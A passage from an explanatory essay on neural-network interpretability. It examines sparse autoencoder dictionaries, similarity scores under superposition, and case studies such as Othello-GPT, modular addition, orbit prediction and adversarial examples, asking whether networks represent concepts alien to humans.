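Many of the entries correspond to things that people have names for, including Margaret Thatcher, Rwanda, sarcasm and flattery. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, and to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. Another responds to mistakes in code. It is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

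Experiments on these entries suggest that the model uses them. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate entry at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they raised the code-error entry on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake. They chose these entries because they were easy to interpret, so the entries aren't typical.

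For a fairer comparison, the team scored 100 randomly chosen entries and 100 randomly chosen neurons much as OpenAI had scored the neurons of GPT-2, with Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, in place of GPT-4. The explanations of entries gave significantly better predictions than the explanations of neurons. People who inspected 50 of each also found the neurons less interpretable, because the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The entries mostly did not duplicate individual neurons, since for 82 percent of the entries sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

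In some older studies, people did the rating themselves. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 test of word vectors in which Faruqui and colleagues used the word intrusion task. People see the words that score highest on one coordinate, plus one word that does not belong, and try to spot the intruder. They picked the right word 57 percent of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71 percent after the researchers converted those vectors into sparse codes. Agreement between people also rose, from 70 to 77 percent.

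The word-vector test bears most directly on whether the concepts were familiar all along. Its sparse codes were computed from the vectors themselves, so the gain in readability came from decoding. The comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet is slightly less clean, because the neurons were in earlier layers and the dictionary entries described the running total to which those layers add their output. Still, a network whose neurons look like nonsense contains a great many directions that people can name, and in the cases tested, these directions change its behaviour as their names suggest. Much of the apparent strangeness therefore came from the encoding.

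The dictionaries are incomplete, however. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept has its own entry depends mostly on how common it is. A concept has about an even chance of an entry when its frequency is roughly one divided by the number of working entries, so one that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. The researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of a complete list, and that finding every feature with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. The dictionaries therefore overrepresent concepts that are common in human text, which are the ones people are most likely to have words for.

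### Dictionaries that depend on the run

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). This suggests that the dictionary entries are not simply the network's own concepts, which we would not expect to depend on the autoencoder's starting weights.

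The amount of disagreement varies. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Leask and colleagues (2025) with two dictionaries of 3,072 entries, in which 94 percent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other pointing in a similar direction. Shi and colleagues also report work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in another run. The entries that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Even the unstable entries lay in the same region of activation space from run to run, though their directions within it differed.

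Leask and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that dictionaries do not consist of canonical units, or units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, and it rebuilt 55 percent of the variance among those directions using about four smaller parts for each. For instance, an entry for French recipes might be the sum of "French" and "recipe". The training loss encourages such combinations because it penalizes one active entry less than two.

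Minimizing the loss can also produce divisions that the network does not have. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, close to the figure for Sonnet, but recovered only 3 of the directions. A different type recovered nearly all of them in the same test. Unlike real features, the artificial directions were random and unrelated, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right entries.

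One of these errors can make a familiar concept look alien. Suppose a network has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with directions of length 1 at right angles. Both are present whenever "short" appears, so a faithful dictionary has two active entries and a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" entry absorbs the S direction, it can rebuild the activation alone, and because the combined direction has length √2, the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The S entry then responds to words that begin with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a dictionary for Gemma, according to Shi and colleagues, and when they removed the "short" entry's contribution, the model became much less confident about the word's first letter. An investigator who knew only the S entry might wonder what strange category it represented, although the model's own feature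 is ordinary and the autoencoder introduced the exception.

The boundaries of the dictionary entries partly reflect the autoencoder's loss and size, which weakens the argument that familiar entries imply familiar concepts in the network. This doesn't suggest that the concepts are unfamiliar, since the eleven entries for San Francisco are no harder to understand than the single entry in the smaller dictionary.

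### Readable entries in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders produce readable entries even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Readable entries alone therefore don't show what a network has learned. The entries are probably readable because text is already full of things we can name. A random network's activations still depend on its input words, so an entry can respond consistently to one word without the network having any concept of what the word means.

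The result depends on what researchers measure. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained dictionaries on a network that predicts moves in chess games and on a copy with random weights. They used the dictionary entries to reconstruct the board position, which is never given to the network as input. The trained network's dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 and the random network's scored 0.01. The random weights preserved information from the input but did not compute where the pieces were. Ordinary probes scored 0.98, so even the trained network's dictionaries missed some of the information.

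Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze parts of it at random values, or forced its directions to stay close to their random starting points, and trained everything else. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. In a test by Makelov and colleagues that required editing particular entries to control how GPT-2 completed a sentence, a dictionary with frozen directions did markedly worse than trained ones. So a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the directions are right, and experiments that change the network's behaviour are stronger evidence. Templeton and colleagues ran such experiments on only a small number of the entries they found.

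### Labels and the unexplained remainder

Even a correct direction can get the wrong label. Claude or a person has to describe each entry in words, and will almost always use concepts that people already have. To check four of their labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activating passages for each, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The passages with the strongest activations all matched their labels well. But this measures only whether the concept is present when the entry is active. An entry that responded only to wolves in snow would get a perfect score under the label "wolves". Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present, and that many entries may stand for something more specific than they could identify.

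People also find patterns very easily. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of cases when they looked at the sentences that most strongly activated an individual coordinate, 82 percent when the sentences came from a random direction, and only 14 percent when the sentences were grouped at random. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

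Asking a labeller to predict activations on new text, as Templeton and colleagues did for their random sample, partly addresses the bias toward familiar concepts, because it penalises labels that are too broad. The autoencoder itself does not assume which concepts it will find. Templeton and colleagues point out that using one would have avoided an early mistake about Othello-GPT, when researchers assumed that the network recorded whether a disc was black or white. The bias therefore comes in mainly when someone names the entries, and better tests of the names can reduce it.

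The remainder is harder to deal with. Some of it certainly represents familiar concepts, since Sonnet has knowledge of the boroughs that have no dictionary entry. Some of it is autoencoder error, such as shrinkage. A larger dictionary reduces the remainder, but perhaps only up to a point. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708 F^(−0.317), where F is the number of entries. By this formula, 16,000 entries leave 31 percent unexplained, a million leave 22 percent, and no dictionary leaves less than about 19 percent. The limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested, and other methods may do better.

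The percentage also doesn't show how much the remainder matters. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's activation patterns for various concepts into a small component, with 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and everything else. They then swapped one concept's component for another's when the model had to name something in a category. The new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the small component, and in 5 percent when they swapped everything else. So a remainder of 35 percent could contain a few unimportant details or something the model relies on heavily. When Marks and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that their dictionaries could not explain, the model performed much worse.

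The unexplained variance could easily contain an alien concept, but a low share of explained variance is not evidence of one. Rare concepts would also be left unexplained, and so would a dense signal, one active on almost every input, because the loss heavily penalizes giving such a signal a dictionary entry.

### Identical features with a similarity score of zero

Comparing networks seems to avoid the labelling problem, because nobody has to name a concept to compute a similarity score. In representational similarity analysis, a standard method in neuroscience and machine learning, researchers give two networks the same inputs. For each network, they tabulate how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. A low score seems to mean that the networks differ in which inputs they represent as similar, and so have different concepts.

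Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that this does not follow. Let z be the list of n feature values for an input and let A be a table whose columns are the directions in which a network stores them, so that the activation is y = Az. The similarity of the activations for inputs i and j is then

y_i · y_j = z_iᵀ G z_j, where G = AᵀA

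G is called the Gram matrix. Its entry for features p and q is the dot product of their directions, so it has the squared lengths on its diagonal and the sources of interference everywhere else. Liu and colleagues assume that the feature values are uncorrelated, with an average of zero and equal variance, and that there are many inputs. If two networks a and b have identical features, the score is then approximately

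Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

Tr(G_a G_b) is the sum of the products of the two matrices' corresponding entries. It depends on the directions of the features but not their values, so it measures how similar the two encodings are. A second common measure, linear centered kernel alignment, has the same formula. A third measure, which predicts one network's neurons from weighted sums of the other's, also depends on both sets of directions.

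The pentagon shows how misleading this can be. Suppose network a arranges its subjects in the order French, recipe, contract law, football, computer code, and network b uses the order French, contract law, computer code, recipe, football. Subjects that are neighbours in one pentagon are two places apart in the other. If all directions have length 1, the entries of each Gram matrix are 1 for a subject with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for the rest.

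| Entries of the Gram matrix | Number | Network a | Network b | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject with itself | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Neighbours in a | 10 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −2.5 |
| Two places apart in a | 10 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −2.5 |

The total is 0, so the score is 0. Both networks represent the same five subjects, and both can read any one of them back exactly. If network b had only rotated the pentagon, all the angles would be the same and the score would be 1, even though the individual neurons would look different.

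Liu and colleagues also consider encodings chosen at random. Suppose that two networks each store the same n = 1,000 features in m = 100 neurons, and that every number in A_a and A_b is an independent random draw from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Tr(G_a G_b) equals the sum of the squared entries of A_b A_aᵀ, which has m² = 10,000 entries. Each is a sum of 1,000 products of independent random numbers, so its square is 1,000 on average, and the total is 10 million. The average of Tr(G²) is mn(m + n + 1), which is 100 × 1,000 × 1,101, or about 110 million. The score is therefore about

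m / (m + n + 1) = 100 / 1,101 ≈ 0.09

The networks have exactly the same features, even though their score is only 0.09. The low score also doesn't mean that information is missing. By the compressed-sensing formula, 100 neurons are in principle enough to recover the features when about 20 features are active, since 20 × ln 50 is about 78, leaving out the unknown constant. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 features, the scores closely matched their formula for the score.

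A worse problem is that the scores can put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose that networks a and b each have 1,000 features, of which they share a proportion u. Multiplying out the averages as before gives an expected score of

u √( m_a m_b / ((m_a + 1,001)(m_b + 1,001)) )

If the networks share all their features but a has 450 neurons and b only 150, the score is 0.20. If they share only 70 percent of their features but both have 450 neurons, the score is 0.22. The pair with less in common gets the higher score, which Liu and colleagues call rank inversion. They found it in simulations with networks of about these sizes.

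### Comparing after decoding

If superposition lowers the similarity scores, decoding the activations first should raise them. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features. When they trained autoencoders with access to the true feature values, the score stayed near 1 as long as the networks had enough neurons for recovery to be possible. Autoencoders that saw only the activations did less well, but still scored much higher than the raw activations. For these autoencoders, the researchers set the number of dictionary entries and the number active at a time to the true values, which nobody would know for a real network.

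Liu and colleagues then compared two real image models, DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They used 630 pairs of layers and 50,000 photographs. For most pairs, the autoencoder's entries for one layer predicted the activations of the other better than the first layer's raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition in real models, as Liu and colleagues say, but the test favours the autoencoders. The two autoencoders were trained together, and part of the loss rewarded each one for reconstructing the other layer's activations. The entries were also computed with a non-linear step, and there were twice as many of them as neurons. Even without superposition, it would not be very surprising if they predicted the other layer better than the raw activations did.

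The calculation of 0.09 depends on the networks' encodings being independent of each other. In real networks they may not be, because the networks share training data and methods, and features that often occur together tend to be arranged similarly. Liu and colleagues mention a counterexample from biology, where some cells, such as those that respond to faces, are much the same across individuals and even species. The more similarly networks encode features, the less misleading raw scores are.

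*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studied a stricter score, which pairs up individual neurons. All three researchers also co-wrote the later paper, so the two papers are not independent. If a neuron in one network responds only to French, and its best match in the other responds equally to French, recipes and football, the correlation between them is at most 1/√3, or 0.58, when the three features are independent. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models on the same 64 features from different random starting points, and almost all the neurons had a best-match correlation below 0.5. Matching the autoencoders' entries instead of the neurons raised the score sharply for models with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for models with 8, possibly because those models had too few features in common.

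The results for full-size image networks were mixed. The researchers trained two copies of each of two architectures from different starting points. Decoding raised the matching score in three of the four layers they tested and lowered it in the fourth, a middle layer of ResNet50. When they used weighted sums to predict one copy's activations from the other's, decoding only the first copy generally improved the score, but decoding both usually lowered it below the score for the raw neurons. They attribute this drop to accumulated reconstruction errors. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might raise scores by constructing something new instead of recovering features that the networks share. A higher score after decoding is therefore only suggestive evidence of shared features, and an unchanged or lower score could result from a poor autoencoder.

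### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world, even if the networks differ in design and training data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances. Part of the evidence for it is that larger models get higher similarity scores. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis.

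Liu and colleagues suggest that this trend could come from encoding. A larger model has more room for its features, so it needs less superposition, and superposition lowers the scores. In the calculation where the networks share the same 1,000 features, increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 900 raises the score from 0.09 to 0.47. This explanation only works if larger models add neurons faster than features. If both grow tenfold, to 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the formula again gives 0.09. Nobody has a reliable count of the features in a real model, so it isn't known which case is more realistic, and the trend might have both causes.

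Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that the trend isn't robust for scores based on the overall arrangement of activations, but they found better agreement in local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are closest to a given input. Liu and colleagues see this as a result of superposition, since squeezing many features into few neurons distorts the overall distances more than it changes which points are close together. Agreement on neighbourhoods may be more useful for comparing concepts, because two networks that represent the same inputs as similar are grouping cases in the same way, which is part of having the same concept.

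Even if networks learn the same features, those features may not be human concepts. If every large model learned a distinction that no person had ever drawn, the scores would rise just as they would for a familiar one. Comparisons with people are rarer. Longon and colleagues used image networks to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs, and replacing the neurons with dictionary entries improved the predictions by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for a vision transformer. The autoencoders were not trained on brain data, so the improvement suggests that some of the entries are closer to what the brain represents than the neurons are. The result covers only the visual system and the features that help predict brain activity. A feature with no counterpart in the brain would not lower the score, because the prediction could give it no weight.

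## Representations that looked alien, case by case

Similarity scores can show that several networks share a feature, but not whether humans share it too, so researchers have to work out what particular networks represent. They have closely studied four cases that looked strange: a language model trained on the board game Othello, a small network that adds, a model that predicts the orbits of planets, and image classifiers that can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture.

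### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps between itself and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no description of the board, the colours or flipping.

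After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At every layer, linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. The researchers concluded that the model does represent the board, but that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

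They also checked that the model uses the information the probes detect. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If N moves were legal, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the model's predictions without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

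*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model's representation of the board had seemed peculiar because of the labels used to probe for it. Working with the same trained model, the researchers labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, whereas their linear probes for black and white never got above about 75 percent.

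A disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Disc | Player to move | Owner (s) | Turn (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the activations contain s and t along two directions. A linear probe can compute only αs + βt + γ, where α, β and γ are constants. The two rows for black discs give α + β + γ and −α − β + γ, which average γ. The two rows for white discs also average γ, so no threshold can separate the black rows from the white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t), which is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. The non-linear probes succeeded because they could themselves compute from s and t whether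 a disc was black or white.

The poor score of the linear probes fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, roughly half the squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 75 percent of the time. A linear probe trained only on positions with Black to move should classify the colours almost perfectly, because "mine" and "black" then mean the same thing.

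Storing who owns each disc, rather than its colour, also simplifies finding legal moves. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, so a network that stores ownership can use one calculation for both players instead of separate ones for Black and White.

Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by pushing toward "empty" left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Earlier edits, which used the wrong labels, had worked almost as well. A successful intervention shows that the model uses the information, but not that the researcher has found the simplest description of it.

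In the grid, Othello-GPT has familiar content in an unfamiliar encoding. The encoding is simple once discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player to move, instead of by colour. Every Othello player already thinks about which discs are theirs. Someone who knew only the words "black" and "white" would have to define "mine" as "black if Black is to move, otherwise white", which sounds as contrived as grue. Nanda and colleagues describe the original mistake of labelling by colour as "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural, since Newton's law divides by the square.

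Later work has mostly confirmed that the model represents the board. A probe might score well even if the model didn't track flips, since many squares can be guessed from who last played on them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing probes with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. It reports that the linear probe for ownership has an accuracy of 0.99, which covers 92 percent of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score. These two figures imply that most of the board is predictable without tracking flips, and that the probe recovers nearly all of what the flips add.

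Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. The board features aligned closely. Even without paired examples to guide the matching, accuracy in identifying the right positions reached 99 percent in some cases. But the activations came from the final layer, where all accurate models are about to predict the same legal moves, so some of the agreement may come from this shared output rather than a shared representation of the board.

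Two other studies suggest that the model's representation of the board does not fully explain how it works. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer with a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether C0 is empty and D1 is the opponent's. These rules explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 neurons. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules matched a pattern that makes a move legal, the model's probability for that move fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases. The same drop occurred in 0.8 percent of cases for moves that were legal for another reason. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effect was weaker. The effect is specific but small, so other mechanisms must help to predict the same moves.

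The remaining 1,135 neurons do not necessarily represent anything strange. Singh and colleagues allowed at most four questions in a row, so they could have missed a rule with five conditions or a neuron that responds by degrees. They also assumed that single neurons are the right unit, which would be wrong if the code is distributed across many neurons.

The strongest challenge comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), who tested in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model relies on the board when it learns something new. They made small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the model a little further on each dataset, and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. If the model generalises from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different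 ones.

Their own Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. That was no better than an untrained copy, which scored 0.71. The trained model scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained copy's 0.84. It was most likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Nanda and colleagues had seen something that may be related. In the endgame, their model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board.

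The probes and the new test measure different things, so the activations can encode the board, and predictions can depend on it, even though further training picks up on something coarser. That coarser category, "positions with the same legal moves", is an unusual way to classify Othello boards, but it can be stated in six words. It therefore belongs with the definable concepts and, like the board, isn't alien.

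### Adding by rotation

Adding hours on a clock is modular addition. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the numbers wrap round at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind chat assistants, to add numbers that wrap round at 113. They showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also began to get the other pairs right.

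The neurons looked odd because their activations rose and fell repeatedly as either of the two numbers increased. One neuron that the researchers plotted had a frequency of 42, so it behaves as if the numbers from 0 to 112 sat on a circle, each 42/113 of a turn past the one before. If such a neuron responds most strongly at 0, the seven numbers that activate it most are 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78 and 105, which are not all even, all prime or close together.

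The list follows a rule: it contains the numbers reached from 0 in up to three steps of 35 in either direction, wrapping round at 113. Three steps up give 35, 70 and 105, and three steps down give 78, 43 and 8. Each step of 35 makes 35 × 42/113 turns around the neuron's circle, which is 13 whole turns plus 1/113 of a turn, so these seven numbers are neighbours on the circle.

The same arithmetic is easier to follow on a clock, with each hour n written as the point (cos 30n°, sin 30n°). The network adds 9 and 5 as follows.

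1. It looks up the points for 9 and 5, which are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5).
2. It combines them using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is two o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The answer 2 scores 1, the highest possible value.

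But 1 and 3 are close behind, at 0.87, and with 113 numbers the runners-up would score 0.998. To widen the gap, the network does the calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores. In the clock example, suppose it also uses frequency 5, at which the hand moves 150° per hour instead of 30°.

| Hours between c and the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
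| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and its nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, almost completely describe the weights that lead from the neurons to the output. When the researchers replaced the network's final scores with a sum of the five predicted cosines, its error on new pairs fell. Performance dropped to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent.

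Nobody teaches children to add this way, but an unfamiliar way of getting from the two inputs to the answer need not involve alien concepts. Each step here represents a number's position on a circle, which anyone who can read a clock understands, and the formulas in step 2 are in school textbooks. In the grid, this is familiar content in an encoding that is hard to interpret until one knows to look for circles.

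The set of numbers that activate a single neuron is a slightly better candidate for something new. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had to coin a term for such sets, "approximate cosets". An ordinary coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. Among the numbers 0 to 5, for example, 1 and 4 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on a neuron's circle, like the seven numbers above. It can be defined in one sentence, and that definition correctly classifies numbers that nobody has tested, so the concept is not alien.

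Networks do not all use the same steps. The procedure above is known as the clock. In another, known as the pizza, the network adds the two points and skips the multiplication in step 2. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives formulas for both. For 9 and 5, the average of the two points is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of seven o'clock, halfway between them. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, the average points to one o'clock, exactly opposite, so later layers have to treat opposite directions as the same answer. The average is also short when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, it is zero, and that frequency contributes nothing.

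Two networks that give the same answers can therefore compute them differently, which earlier researchers took as evidence against the idea that networks converge. McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and only the right answer lies in all the cosets. They model this on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for instance, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. They found this structure in transformers and simpler networks of up to four layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports circles and a few frequencies in a network that reads its inputs one at a time, and fits the sums of angles in that network's last layer with errors below 1 percent.

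Whether these networks share a method depends on how abstractly one describes it. Their concepts are easier to compare than their methods because all the networks represent numbers as positions on circles. Researchers also had advantages here that they would not have with a chat assistant. They could list every possible input, they knew the right answer to each, and they could detect the repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool well suited to that task.

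### A planet model without a law of gravity

The Othello and modular addition models contained something definite to find, but the model for which Vafa and colleagues developed their test may not. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

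Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions, because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had gone beyond prediction and learned something like Newton's law.

The researchers trained the model further on examples of gravitational force, then had it predict the force in other solar systems. They looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to cos(sin(0.48/m₁)), neither of which includes the distance between the bodies. When they gave a comparison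 model the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression returned Newton's law every time.

These formulas look like alien physics, but symbolic regression returns its best formula whether or not the numbers follow a law. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the first formula gives much the same force everywhere. The simulated planets orbit at average distances from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and over that range the factor 1/r² alone changes almost 20,000-fold. The formula misses nearly all of this variation, so it probably describes the errors in a set of bad predictions, and it is little evidence of how the model predicts orbits.

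The formulas also fail to apply in the same way to new cases, which any concept should do. All five samples used the same further-trained model, yet the formula changed with the sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it built a different law each time.

The path of a light planet reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which could have made the test unfair. To allow for this, the researchers included two force values from every test system in the further training. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

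A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their method compares a model with a theory the researcher has to supply. A model that relied on some other coherent account of the planets would also do badly on a test for Newton's, and its predictions of Newton's force could look just as chaotic.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for another account and found a familiar one. They first attributed the original model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. The model therefore had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distance, let alone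 the force.

The Othello case suggests caution about this diagnosis, because a linear probe can score poorly even when the information is present in another form. The model's predictions were accurate to a tiny fraction of an orbit, so it must have had access to precise positions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could store positions non-linearly, but reply that other settings can produce a good linear map.

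They then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet, a sun of fixed mass, and coordinates given directly as numbers. They varied how many past positions the model received. Applying Newton's law requires only the last two, which give the planet's position and velocity, but fitting an ellipse requires more.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
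|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model with a short memory represented the quantities Newton would have calculated, while one with a long memory represented those Kepler would have calculated. The model with the long memory predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors. So a network may fail to learn Newton's law because it can predict well without it.

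These results are less decisive than the table suggests. The force and the ellipse both follow from the planet's position and motion, so a probe for either can do fairly well on a network that uses the other. This is presumably why even the lower scores are 0.9. Liu and colleagues used only probes, and didn't edit the activations to see whether the predictions change as they should. They also left out the original problem's multiple planets and two different time intervals.

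The orbit models therefore don't provide an example of an alien concept. If the small models represent what the probes suggest, people have known their content for more than 300 years. The large model doesn't fit the grid, because the grid classifies features and nobody has identified a stable feature in that model. It may rely on many local rules of thumb that work for orbits like those in its training data. Each rule might be simple, but the collection would be hard to summarise because no general idea would connect them. This differs from the reasons for difficulty considered so far.

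### Adversarial examples

An image network may label a slightly altered photograph of a cat "truck" even though a person sees no difference from the original. Such adversarial examples look like evidence that the network detects something in pictures that people do not, but researchers still disagree about whether it does.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the right label on ordinary images but do not survive small changes. For example, a cat photograph might contain a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats. A small alteration could replace it with a texture that is more common in pictures of trucks, and the network would respond correctly to a pattern that people had not noticed.

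Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered training pictures so that a network would assign them to a different class, relabelled the pictures to match, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set was full of wrong labels. Yet the new network correctly classified ordinary photographs far more often than chance. This was possible only if the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class.

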